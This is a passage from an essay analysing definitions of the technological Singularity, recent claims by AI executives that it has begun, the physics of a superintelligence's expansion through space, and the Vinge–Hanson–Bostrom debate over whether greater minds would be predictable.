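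The "almost" covers cases in which the language has no other words for the subject. People who ban the word "good", for example, might have no way to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare. "Singularity" is clearly not one, because people can say everything they want to about minds, growth and planets without it.

We can try the test on the opening scenario by adding dates. A series of machines improve one another from 2035 until 2040, when the last of them is a superintelligence. In 2041 it takes over the design of spacecraft. It launches the first probes in 2045, and by 2445 the sphere has a radius of two hundred light-years. A follower of Good dates the Singularity to 2035–2040, and a follower of Vinge dates it to 2040 or 2041. A third person, who counts the expansion, says the Singularity began in 2045 and is still going on in 2445.

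If they couldn't use the word "Singularity", the three of them would agree on when machines first improved one another, when a greater mind first existed and when the first asteroid disappeared. They could write a joint history of all four centuries, so their argument about the date is only about what the word means.

They agree so easily because the scenario hands them the facts. People arguing about the actual future have no such history to sign, and when they give up the word, several disagreements survive:

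- How would the sphere grow, and would its growth ever resemble the runaway on Earth?
- Could people living before the first launch have predicted it?
- Would a superintelligence have to expand, and could much simpler machines do the same thing without one?
- Which of these events matters most, and which is the last one that people could prevent?

The first three questions have factual answers, at least in principle. The fourth depends partly on values, since someone who cares most about how many minds will ever live may choose a different event from someone who cares about the people alive in 2040.

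By Chalmers's standard, though, a surviving disagreement belongs to the original dispute only if settling it would make the parties agree. Someone who uses Vinge's definition and someone who defines the Singularity by expansion might both accept that the sphere was predictable and still date the Singularity differently, so for them predictability is a separate subject. But if two people both define the Singularity as a failure of prediction, and only one thinks the sphere was foreseeable, then their whole dispute is about predictability and is not verbal. Chalmers makes the general point that the same sentence can start a verbal argument between one pair of people and a substantive argument between another.

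This diagnosis is easy to overuse. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal is a severe accusation with "a heavy burden of proof", because philosophers usually express themselves carefully and the charge makes their work pointless. The burden should be somewhat lighter for writing on the Singularity, because Vinge named two different essences of the Singularity in one essay.

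### The case for keeping the word

An author can stop using the term, as Bostrom did in *Superintelligence* (2014). He notes that Vinge and Kurzweil had made the idea popular, then turns to more precise terms. The book is no worse for the change, but Bostrom was writing about one subject and could choose his own vocabulary. The word is harder to avoid for people who want to know whether Vinge's forecast came true or what a newspaper means by it.

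Sometimes the choice of words also has consequences. Chalmers mentions laws, contracts and promises, where people may have to settle a verbal question before they can act. If two friends bet on whether the Singularity will happen by 2045, they have to agree on what the word means to decide who won, even if their dispute is only verbal. Chalmers adds that words such as "torture" and "terrorism" have power in politics, whatever distinctions philosophers draw. "The Singularity" probably has a little of that power. An announcement that it has begun could excite investors or alarm legislators who would have ignored a report on benchmark scores.

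A better reason to keep the word is that it can name a combination. Vinge believed that greater minds would cause very rapid change and a loss of understanding, so all three would arrive together. Similarly, doctors often name a syndrome before they know why its symptoms occur together, and the name is useful as long as the symptoms still do. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* takes this approach. Its definition has several elements, the fourth of which is inherent unpredictability, and it argues that people can be sure a change will be profound without knowing what form it will take. That is reasonable, but such a definition needs a rule for cases where only some of its elements occur.

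Anyone who keeps the word has to decide whose definition to use. Vinge's governs his own work and whatever people say about "Vinge's Singularity", since readers who apply a later meaning there may credit or blame him for a forecast he never made. He has a weaker claim to set the meaning for everybody, and he never tried to. Ulam's report of his conversation with von Neumann came first, as Vinge acknowledged. In the 1993 essay, Vinge adopted "the Singularity" only "for the purposes of this paper", and in 1998 he agreed with Sandberg that people can reasonably use the term in several ways.

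The other candidate is common usage, which listeners will understand and which can change if specialists offer a useful distinction. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows from Linnaeus that it has lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus could agree on all of the whale's anatomy and still disagree about what to call it, but English speakers eventually adopted the biologists' word.

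The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when AI exceeds human intelligence. This is close to Vinge's definition, though his also includes superintelligence that arises from enhanced humans or computer networks. Neither definition requires superintelligence to spread through the universe.

### Announcements that it has begun

The heads of AI companies use the word more loosely. Altman's blog post of June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity*, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His next sentence says that humanity is close to building superintelligence, so by his own account nobody had built it yet, which rules out Vinge's definition. A definition based on unpredictability doesn't fit well either, because he finds the situation "much less weird than it seems like it should be". A definition based on expansion through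 the universe is also ruled out, because he writes that "we still can't easily go to space". Altman needs a definition based on growth, in which the Singularity starts when the takeoff does. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, read him that way and took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made a similar announcement in January 2026. According to LaPresse (2026), he said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", and described it as an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. The two statements are consistent only if the Singularity is a process that begins before AI surpasses human intelligence,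 at what he called "a point of no return". That would be a growth definition with the added condition of irreversibility, which is hard to test. Nobody has shown that a war, a ban or a shortage of chips couldn't stop AI progress.

At the start of February, Elon Musk described a new social network where AI agents talk to one another as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026). This could fit Vinge's definition, since one of his four routes was a large network that wakes up as a superhuman entity. But Musk would need evidence that the network as a whole could think better than people do, because humans have talked to one another on social networks for years without producing a greater mind.

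Electrek (2026) treats Musk's statements as part of a pattern. In 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, would arrive by 2025, and when it hadn't, he moved the date to 2026. That record is a reason to discount his forecasts, but "we have entered the Singularity" isn't exactly a forecast. Whether it is true depends on the definition of the Singularity, and he has given more than one.

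In July 2026 Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). Being "in" the singularity suggests a period rather than a moment, so he probably needs a definition like Kurzweil's, a time of rapid and irreversible change. Kurzweil would consider the announcement early, since he expected human-level AI around 2029 and an essential merger of people and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Those dates are forecasts and not part of his definition, so Altman could be right if Kurzweil's forecasts were too late. But Altman would have to show that human life has already changed irreversibly, and Fortune still describes humanity as "on the cusp" of an era in which technology exceeds human abilities.

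Musk gave a reason when he repeated his claim around the end of July, and Axios quotes him as saying, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence has been true for a long time. Pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, and chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is stricter, requiring superiority in practically every field. If "many things" is enough, Musk has to say how many, and depending on the number, the Singularity could have begun in almost any recent year.

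Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, rejects all of this in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He adds that nobody knows what the word means and that Altman's blog post never defines it. Taken literally, the first claim implies that Marcus can't know that the Singularity hasn't arrived. He may mean that it hasn't arrived on any definition worth having, which is defensible.

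Chalmers's test works quite well on this dispute. Without the word, Altman and Marcus would probably still disagree about how close anyone is to superintelligence, so they aren't only arguing about language. An interviewer could avoid the word and ask Altman whether any AI now improves itself without human help, and whether any is better than the best people at nearly everything. Other people could then check his answers.

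## How an expansion through space would grow, and who would see it coming

Several definitions of the Singularity depend on growth, so it matters how the sphere in the opening scenario would grow. Self-copying machines could repeatedly double their total mass as they took a planet apart. The frontier between the stars can't grow exponentially like that, however fast it moves.

### Taking a planet apart

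Suppose that one kilogram of self-copying machinery starts work on the Earth and doubles its mass every year. After n years its mass is 2ⁿ kilograms. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, or a little more than 2⁸², so the machinery would match it after about 82 years. If it doubled every month, it would take about seven years. The initial mass hardly matters, since starting with a tonne would save only ten doublings.

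For most of the 82 years, people on Earth might not notice much. Ten years before the end, the machinery would still amount to about a thousandth of the planet, and half of the Earth would disappear in the final year.

Long before then, the machines would probably run short of energy. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the sunlight the Earth intercepts at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If processing a kilogram of rock took one megajoule, which is less than the energy needed to melt it, all that sunlight could process about 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms a year. The machines would reach this limit after about 62 doublings, with a millionth of the Earth converted. From then on they would add the same mass every year, and converting the rest of the planet would take nearly a million years.

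Nuclear fusion could supply more energy, but nearly all of it would end up as heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it from its surface. If the machines processed half of the Earth in one year, using only a megajoule per kilogram, the surface would have to glow at about 7,600 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun. No machinery made of ordinary matter would survive that. The builders could spread the material out in space, where it would have more area to radiate from, but lifting a kilogram away from the Earth takes about another 60 megajoules.

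Armstrong and Sandberg worked out a plan of this kind for Mercury, which is smaller and closer to the Sun. It begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch material into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes new collectors that beam energy back to the mine. They assume that a third of the captured sunlight arrives as useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into launching material, and that half of the material is suitable. At those rates, a square kilometre of collectors could launch enough material in five years to make several hundred more square kilometres. Processing each batch and putting it in place also takes five years. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of it taken apart in the last four.

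Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge some difficulties, such as cooling Mercury's core while machines dig it up. But they argue that the details matter little as long as the feedback works, because exponential growth makes up for a slow start. The growth ends once the collectors surround the Sun, because no sunlight is left to catch.

A whole civilisation would meet the same limit. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2020) reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, in about 400 years people would need all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, and in about 1,350 years they would need the Sun's entire output. To keep growing after that, they would need other stars.

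### Why the wave slows down

At constant speed v, the sphere has a radius of vt after t years and a volume of (4/3)πv³t³. The volume is increasing at 4πv³t² per year. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the relative growth rate, which is simply

3/t.

A faster wave encloses more stars, but at any given age it grows by the same percentage as a slower one. The volume of either doubles whenever its age increases by 26 per cent, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

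| Age of the wave | Growth per year | Time until the volume next doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 3% | 26 years |
| 400 years | 0.75% | 104 years |
| 1,000 years | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 1 million years | 0.0003% | 260,000 years |

By its hundredth year, the wave's growth has slowed to about the rate that Vinding gives for the world economy, and it keeps slowing after that. The wave also never grows as fast as machinery that doubles every year. A sphere expanding at a steady speed grows that fast only for its first four years or a little longer, and at half the speed of light the first probe needs more than eight years to reach even the nearest star.

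The formula 3/t has a mathematical singularity at t = 0, the moment of launch, whereas hyperbolic growth has one at a future time. The growth rate goes to infinity at launch because the sphere starts with no volume. Nothing dramatic happens to the probes then, and the formula is useless until they have reached a fair number of stars.

Even cubic growth overestimates the expansion after the first thousand years or so. Near the Sun, the disc that holds most of the Milky Way's stars is only about a thousand light-years thick. Once the sphere is wider than that, it can add many stars only along the disc, and the growth rate falls toward 2/t. When the probes have settled the whole galaxy, the next large one, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years away. Growth becomes roughly cubic again only at distances of hundreds of millions of light-years, where galaxies are spread fairly evenly.

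Counting stars leaves out the refinement that Moravec expected behind the frontier, which could raise the growth rate greatly for a while. But Vinding cites two calculations that suggest the faster growth couldn't last. Seth Lloyd found that if computers kept doubling in performance every two years, a one-kilogram machine would reach the limits of physics within 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that no civilisation could keep up that kind of doubling for more than 600 years, even if it colonised space at the speed of light. Once computers are as good as physics permits, computing can grow only by adding matter, and the supply of matter grows at 3/t or less.

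For anyone who defines the Singularity by explosive growth, then, the cosmic phase is a slowdown. The explosion happens on Earth and perhaps again, briefly, around each new star. The wave does add more stars each year as it ages, from seven or eight a year when it is 40 years old to about 750 a year when it is 400. But yearly gains also rise in almost everything else that grows, including a savings account at a fixed rate of interest.

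### Six hours of sunlight

All of this assumes that the probes can be built. Armstrong and Sandberg's study makes the most detailed case for this, by showing that each step is compatible with known physics and resembles something nature or engineers already do. For the replicator, the part that copies itself at the destination, they chose a mass of 30 grams, including its AI. They point out that an acorn can weigh one gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a large factory that makes more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas.

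A fixed launcher near the Sun, such as a long barrel of electromagnets, can accelerate a probe, but the probe has to carry its own fuel for braking, which makes up most of its mass. A probe that uses a fission rocket to slow a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light must have a mass of about 31 tonnes at launch, a million times its payload. Better fuels allow faster probes.

| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
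|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| None | 1 kg | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes |

The last column assumes that a swarm of collectors around the Sun sends all its power to the launchers, and that at least two probes go to every reachable galaxy. The study's title, *Eternity in six hours*, comes from the fusion case. The probe without a rocket relies on the universe's expansion to slow it down, which works only for very distant galaxies and takes an extremely long time. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would use about 750 to 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short by astronomical standards.

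In this plan, the probes fly straight to their target galaxies, perhaps with one or two stops near the Milky Way, rather than hopping from star to star. Each one that arrives sends out a second generation of probes to the stars around it.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They calculated that about 31 probes would have to be sent to each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and rounded this up to 40. But the number rises exponentially with dust density. With ten times as many dangerous grains, it would be 31¹⁰, or several hundred trillion probes per galaxy. They concede that it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

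In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) revisited the problem and found reasons for both more caution and more optimism. He noted recent evidence that interstellar space may contain more heavy grains than the standard models allow, and he added heating as another limit, because gas strikes a fast probe like a beam of protons. He also found that probes could travel much further than the original plan allowed. A probe coasting through an expanding universe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes. If it stopped every billion years to refuel and accelerate again, a probe launched at half the speed of light could travel 86 per cent further, bringing more than six times as many galaxies within reach.

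The study makes a good case that physics permits an expansion like this. It is weaker evidence that anyone could carry one out, since self-replicating probes are still hypothetical and these would have to work after millions of years in space.

### The edge of what anyone can reach

The expansion of the universe also limits how far a superintelligence could spread, whatever its technology. Space between distant galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so light sent from Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls the region inside this distance the affectable universe. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe, and that about three galaxies leave it every year.

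Three galaxies a year is about one part in five billion of the total. Ord concludes that a civilisation could wait millions of years before setting out if the delay made its ships slightly faster or its survival slightly more likely. Waiting 150 billion years would be a mistake, because by then only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach.

Ships travelling at a steady half of light speed could go half as far, so they could reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. That is far more than the 116 million in Armstrong and Sandberg's fission case, partly because Ord assumes that the ships keep regaining their speed and partly because he uses a higher estimate of the number of galaxies.

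This limit makes the wave even less like a singularity, because it can only ever reach a finite number of galaxies. At the speed of light, it would take 30 billion years to reach half of those galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99 per cent. After roughly 20 billion years, even the number of galaxies added each year would start to fall.

Ord's figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Small differences in the measured values barely change the limit. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts it at 16.7 billion light-years, compared with Ord's 16.5 billion. A change in dark energy would matter more. If it weakened enough that the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies that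 ships could eventually reach. If it grew stronger, space would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. In 2025 astronomers working on the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy is weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. Ord's limit is therefore less certain than it looked when he wrote, but even a large revision wouldn't affect the first few million years of a civilization's expansion.

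### How much warning outsiders would get

People a hundred light-years from Earth would learn of the launch when its light reached them. At distance d, the light takes d/c years to arrive and the probes take d/v. The difference is the warning time:

d/v − d/c = d(1/v − 1/c).

This ignores the expansion of space, which makes little difference up to a few hundred million light-years. In the opening scenario, v is half the speed of light, so the light arrives after 100 years and the probes after 200. That leaves a century of warning, though faster probes would leave much less.

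| Speed of the wave | Warning at 100 light-years | Warning at 1 billion light-years | Share of the distance already covered when the launch becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 100 years | 1 billion years | 50% |
| 0.8c | 25 years | 250 million years | 80% |
| 0.99c | 1 year | 10 million years | 99% |
| 0.9999c | 4 days | 100,000 years | 99.99% |

The last column shows why the warnings are so short. Olson points out that when observers first see the expansion begin, its frontier has already covered a fraction v/c of the distance to them. Through a telescope, a wave moving at 0.99c would seem to approach at 99 times the speed of light, because it is much closer than it looks.

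These figures hold only if the launch is visible, and it may not be. In an earlier paper, *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations at cosmological distances* (2015), Olson allows for a delay between the arrival of the probes and any change that outsiders could see. The delay shortens the warning by the same amount. For people a hundred light-years from a wave moving at 0.99c, a delay of just over a year would leave no warning. But builders who followed Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would have to surround their star with collectors before the main launch, and astronomers nearby might notice it dimming a few years earlier.

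A civilisation could also hide on purpose. Ord describes one that settles each galaxy quietly and delays any visible engineering until the light from it can no longer overtake the frontier. Nobody outside would see anything until the probes arrived. The civilisation would waste starlight while it waited, but a patient one might accept that.

### A barrier to signals and a barrier to understanding

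This lack of warning is not strictly a horizon, because light would arrive before any probe, and everyone in the path of the wave could in principle get news of it first. *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology* distinguishes the limits of present-day telescopes from limits that would remain with perfect ones. An astronomer who fails to notice a distant star growing dim has run into the first kind of limit.

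The edge of the affectable universe is a true horizon. A civilisation 20 billion light-years away will never see a launch that takes place on Earth today, and the probes will never reach it, unless it or its descendants travel toward the expansion. The horizon therefore hides the expansion only from civilisations that the probes can't reach.

People in the wave's path need enough warning to act. Ten million years is far longer than our species has existed and should be enough for almost any response, while one year might only be enough to confirm the observation and debate it. If we define a horizon as the point where the warning becomes too short to use, its position depends on how quickly a civilisation can act, so two civilisations on neighbouring planets could have different horizons.

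Vinge's barrier separates ordinary minds from greater ones, and better signals don't remove it. The engineers who built the superintelligence may be in the same room with it, with every measurement they could want, and still have no idea what it will do next. Distance, by contrast, limits even a superintelligence. A second one a thousand light-years away might understand the first perfectly well once it heard of it, but it couldn't know that the first existed for a thousand years, because no signal travels faster than light.

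Waiting is enough to overcome a delay in signals, though not the other barrier, and one good observation may reveal a great deal. Ord shows that a spherical expansion would look egg-shaped from outside, with the pointed end toward the observer, because light from its near side has a shorter distance to travel. From that shape, astronomers could work out where the expansion began, how fast it is moving and how far it has actually reached. Olson thinks that its large-scale growth may well be easier to model than the engineering of a single solar system, because the universe is much the same everywhere and a civilisation trying to expand as fast as possible has few ways to do it. Astronomers in its path might therefore be able to calculate when it will arrive without knowing what the civilisation intends to build.

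## Whether prediction fails once greater minds exist

Those astronomers would be observing an expansion that had already begun. Bostrom went further in his 1998 reply to Vinge, claiming that people could predict the expansion before any superintelligence existed. He gave the colonisation wave as an example of something we can foresee beyond the Singularity with reasonable confidence. If he was right, the expansion is evidence that prediction still works, so anyone who defines the Singularity as a failure of prediction can't count the expansion as the Singularity.

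Bostrom pointed out that the claim of unpredictability is a strong one. It means that we know little about the world after greater minds arrive and can't find out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they couldn't tell which present actions would help. A single sound forecast would refute the claim. Nobody has observed a superintelligence deciding what to do with a galaxy, so whether Bostrom's forecast is sound depends on his reasons for it.

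### Tracks and attractors

Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, argued that a civilisation like ours has only a few possible destinations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As technology and knowledge improve, people get better at making the world match their desires.
2. They also learn to change the desires themselves, for example with drugs or implants, and they do this according to what they want to want.
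3. The people or machines with the most influence share only a few basic desires of that kind.
4. The civilisation therefore heads for one of a few end states, each containing as much as possible of whatever those agents value.

His "track hypothesis" is that a civilisation that has started along a route to an end state is unlikely to leave it, so he called the routes tracks and the end states attractors. The possible end states he listed include the most total pleasure, the deepest spiritual experience, the most reproduction, and the most practical power, such as safety and computing. He also included annihilation, where a track could end even if nobody wants it.

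Bostrom illustrated the idea with a story he called somewhat ludicrous. In it, every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, with roughly equal probability. The one that appears takes over the planet, secures its converts with brain implants, and then rebuilds as much of the cosmos as it can into giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions praising its god. An observer who knew all this in advance could predict the centrifuges but not which god's name would fill the galaxy.

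Step 3 is the weakest. Influential people today want many different things, and they often compromise. A civilisation with a thousand powerful factions might end up as a patchwork that maximised no single thing. Bostrom said he was giving only fragments of an argument and that the full argument would probably need a book.

Predicting the colonisation wave, however, doesn't require knowing which track we are on. Builders who wanted pleasure and builders who wanted prayer wheels would both need matter and energy, so their expansions could look alike from a distance. In *The Future of Humanity*, a short chapter in a philosophy handbook, Bostrom (2009) wrote that from the outside the process might take "a very simple and predictable form", a sphere of technology centred on the Earth. What happened inside, including what kinds of lives and experiences it contained, if any, would depend on how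 the process started and developed. In 1998 he had expected the wave, but by 2009 he thought it only possible.

Someone who can't foresee next year's elections may still be able to foresee a galaxy-sized event. Bostrom explains why in a longer essay of the same year and title. He writes that it may be very hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but easy to say that after five hours she will have arrived. He applies the same idea to technology, conjecturing that if research never stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares this to pouring sand into a box, which will fill if you keep pouring, although where the sand piles up first depends on how you pour.

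Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, reached a similar view with a gloomier argument. He thought it hard to forecast our descendants' abilities through even a few more doublings of the economy, because important innovations are hard to anticipate. The only way to forecast a million years ahead, he wrote, is to assume that by then they have long since reached hard limits that we can already foresee. On this view, the decade after the first superintelligence could be harder to predict than the state of the galaxy a million years later. If so, Vinge's opaque wall would hide the near future, but people could still predict a few broad features of the distant future.

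### What the forecast assumes about goals and rivals

Bostrom gave two reasons why a civilisation with self-replicating probes would send them out. It can get more of whatever it values by colonising space than by staying at home. Expansion is also safer, because a single aggressive civilisation elsewhere would eventually arrive and turn other civilisations' planets into its own constructions. He concluded that the best strategy seemed to be expanding as far as possible in all directions.

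The argument from values holds only if more matter would help the superintelligence achieve its goal. More matter would help it produce more pleasure, computing or park benches. It would help much less if the superintelligence wants to keep one garden exactly as it is, because a second galaxy would add nothing except perhaps some protection. Anyone who forecasts that superintelligence will spread through the universe is therefore assuming that its goal is open-ended.

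The reason about safety applies only if rivals are possible, and rivals also affect how fast a superintelligence would expand. If nobody else might claim the galaxies, it loses very little by waiting a million years, as Ord showed. It could also save fuel by travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. Sandberg says the best way to settle the universe depends on the settlers' aims and competitors, including a possible faction of their own civilisation. Bostrom's "substantial fraction of the speed of light" makes most sense if there is a race or the superintelligence is impatient.

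Dan Clemmensen raised this objection to Hanson's own forecasts in July 1998, two months before the debate with Vinge. Hanson had offered him a paper with mathematical predictions about behaviour after the Singularity. Clemmensen praised the reasoning but said that it started from unsupported assumptions, mainly that a superintelligence wants to expand and that there is more than one. He added that a superintelligence might find no mistake in the paper's deductions and still work out by introspection that all superintelligences would want to merge.

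Clemmensen's suggestion is an example of a more general objection, which Bostrom had raised to his own argument. Perhaps every superintelligence finds a sound reason not to colonise indiscriminately. Its civilisation then stays at home, either because the superintelligence is in charge or because it explains the reason so clearly that any government would accept it. Bostrom used the name "strong convergence hypothesis" for the idea that all sufficiently advanced cultures come to agree, and thought it less implausible than it first appears.

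This is the most serious threat to his forecast, because human forecasters could do everything right and still miss the reason. The forecast isn't worthless, though, because an unknown reason could also favour expansion, perhaps more strongly than anything on Bostrom's list. People who can't see either reason should be less confident in the wave, but they don't have to think expansion and staying at home are equally likely.

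The fact that we see no aliens doesn't settle whether prediction fails once greater minds exist. In 1993 Vinge wondered whether we see none because advanced civilisations are too strange to interact with. Bostrom's forecast implies that we would notice them, since a passing colonisation wave might turn the whole planet into a computer. He considered it extraordinary to suppose that none of billions of civilisations would ever launch a probe, so he thought it more likely that life or intelligence rarely evolves. That would explain why we see no aliens without contradicting his forecast, but it would also mean that nobody had ever tested it.

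### Goldfish, insects and general reasoning

Vinge's best-known reason for doubting such forecasts is that greater minds would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. A goldfish may learn that a hand above the tank means food, but no explanation could teach it that the hand belongs to an accountant who is worried about a mortgage.

Hanson thought the comparison put minds on a single scale, with each unable to understand those well above it. He saw a threshold instead. Goldfish don't understand us because they apparently can't think in abstractions at all. Human language and reasoning are general enough to express and work through an enormous range of ideas, including ideas about minds very different from ours. He pointed out that even quite stupid computer programs can deal with almost anything explained to them in enough detail. Groups can also understand more than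 individuals. The staff of an aircraft manufacturer together understand every part of a large aircraft, though no single person does.

The computer science behind this argument is sound. Given enough time and memory, a machine that can follow any program can carry out any computation that another computer can. Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, concluded that the gap between humans and greater minds would be like the gap between a small computer and a large one, not the one between a wristwatch and a computer.

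But "enough time and memory" is a demanding condition. Suppose that an AI model needs 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word. A person with pencil and paper could do them all, but at one a second, without sleep, they would take more than 6,000 years. The person might still have no idea why the model produced that word, since carrying out steps isn't the same as understanding them. Hanson is right that human thought has no obvious limit like a goldfish's, but people still might not understand a superintelligence quickly enough for the understanding to be useful.

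Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email discussion, accepted the animal comparison. He wrote that it is unfair to ask whether insects understand people, because they don't understand anything in our sense. They do have models of the world built into their behaviour, though, and these often predict us well enough for an insect's purposes. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible, since some humans try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple aspects of greater minds while missing nearly everything that mattered to them.

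The insects in Finney's example survived, but others did not. In the 1870s swarms of the Rocky Mountain locust covered large parts of the American West. The species was extinct by the early twentieth century, probably because settlers ploughed and irrigated the river valleys where it laid its eggs. The locusts could recognise a large moving animal, but their behaviour had not prepared them for agriculture. If we are like those insects, our simple predictions may hold while greater minds act like something we already know, and fail without warning when they do something new.

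Clemmensen and Hanson argued about how often that would happen. Hanson thought that today's best bankers know things relevant to banking after the Singularity, and that we already know more about the year 2098 than people did in 1898. He said that knowledge of the future grows gradually, so there is no point beyond which it suddenly drops to nothing. Clemmensen guessed that a single superintelligence would have no use for banking. This was a fair reply to Hanson's example, since a lone mind can presumably lend itself money without a bank, but it did not answer his point that there is no sudden drop in knowledge.

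### Limits that bind any mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for predictions that don't require us to understand greater minds. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that predicting something rarely means being certain of it. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. To make a prediction, we only need reason to think some futures are more likely than others, or to rule some out.

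Physics rules out some abilities, even for a superintelligence. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, and Nielsen took this as one of several reasons to think that even a superintelligence couldn't signal faster than light. He also gave an example of a limit that people had already discovered. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies an unknown quantum state, using only basic facts about the theory that physicists had known since the 1920s. Humans can evidently discover limits on greater minds without new experiments, and long before such minds exist.

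Nielsen's most unusual example is a computer science problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of simple logical switches, and working out its output is easy if you have a complete diagram. In this problem, you get only a short description of the circuit, which may have exponentially more switches than the description has symbols. Nielsen wrote that nobody can solve this problem efficiently, even with a quantum computer. A superintelligence could in principle solve it by computing for long enough, but it would run out of time or space even for inputs of modest size.

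Nielsen conceded that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how politics or economics would develop. His approach works well for predicting how fast the sphere can expand, because relativity limits the speed of its edge whatever the builders are like, but it can't be used to predict what they will build.

In his reply, Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the Singularity any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not attainable. He had been less willing to accept limits in general when he answered Gregory Benford, warning that some barriers we regard as immutable "may simply be misconceptions on our part".

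### Vinge's mild and strong claims

Vinge noticed that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, while the 1998 commentators mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He responded by separating two claims. The mild one is that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be less knowable, which he considered "still very credible". The strong one is that superhumans would be entirely beyond our understanding. He still believed this, but only as an intuition, and he admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson.

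He had also become more sympathetic to Hanson's view over the previous five or ten years. He wrote that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no cleverer than a person. Most of what happens in our minds is unconscious, and a superhuman might have far more unconscious thought, sorting and connecting huge amounts of information. It would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. You might have an ordinary conversation with it about its plans but learn little about where its ideas came from, because it wouldn't know.

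This satisfied Hanson more than the rest of the exchange did. He wrote on 7 September that he no longer thought Vinge literally meant "unknowable", though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". He found "qualitatively less understandable" hard to object to. He thought they really disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people, he believed, would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine after a billion more years of improving their technology. But Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson thought that so radical a claim needed much more support.

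Hanson also called the word "unknowable" a mental block that stopped many clever people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. He complained that Vinge's fans regularly scolded anyone who tried, and he asked Vinge to scold the fans. Vinge didn't quite do so, but he said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans and that, if the transition was slow, it was "a matter of life and death" for people to do so.

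The complaint doesn't show that the strong claim is false, since a true claim can be discouraging, but it does affect who has to provide an argument. Bostrom observed that "we can't know anything about these matters" is itself a philosophical thesis, which its proponents must defend like any other. Vinge had offered an intuition and some analogies. Those are reasonable grounds for a novelist to be cautious about settings he can't imagine, but not enough to justify telling other people to stop investigating. His mild claim doesn't have this problem, because knowing less than before is no reason to give up.

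### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky later stated Vinge's point more precisely and named it "Vingean uncertainty". The more intelligent an agent is, the less able we are to predict exactly what it will do, but we may be more confident about the result.

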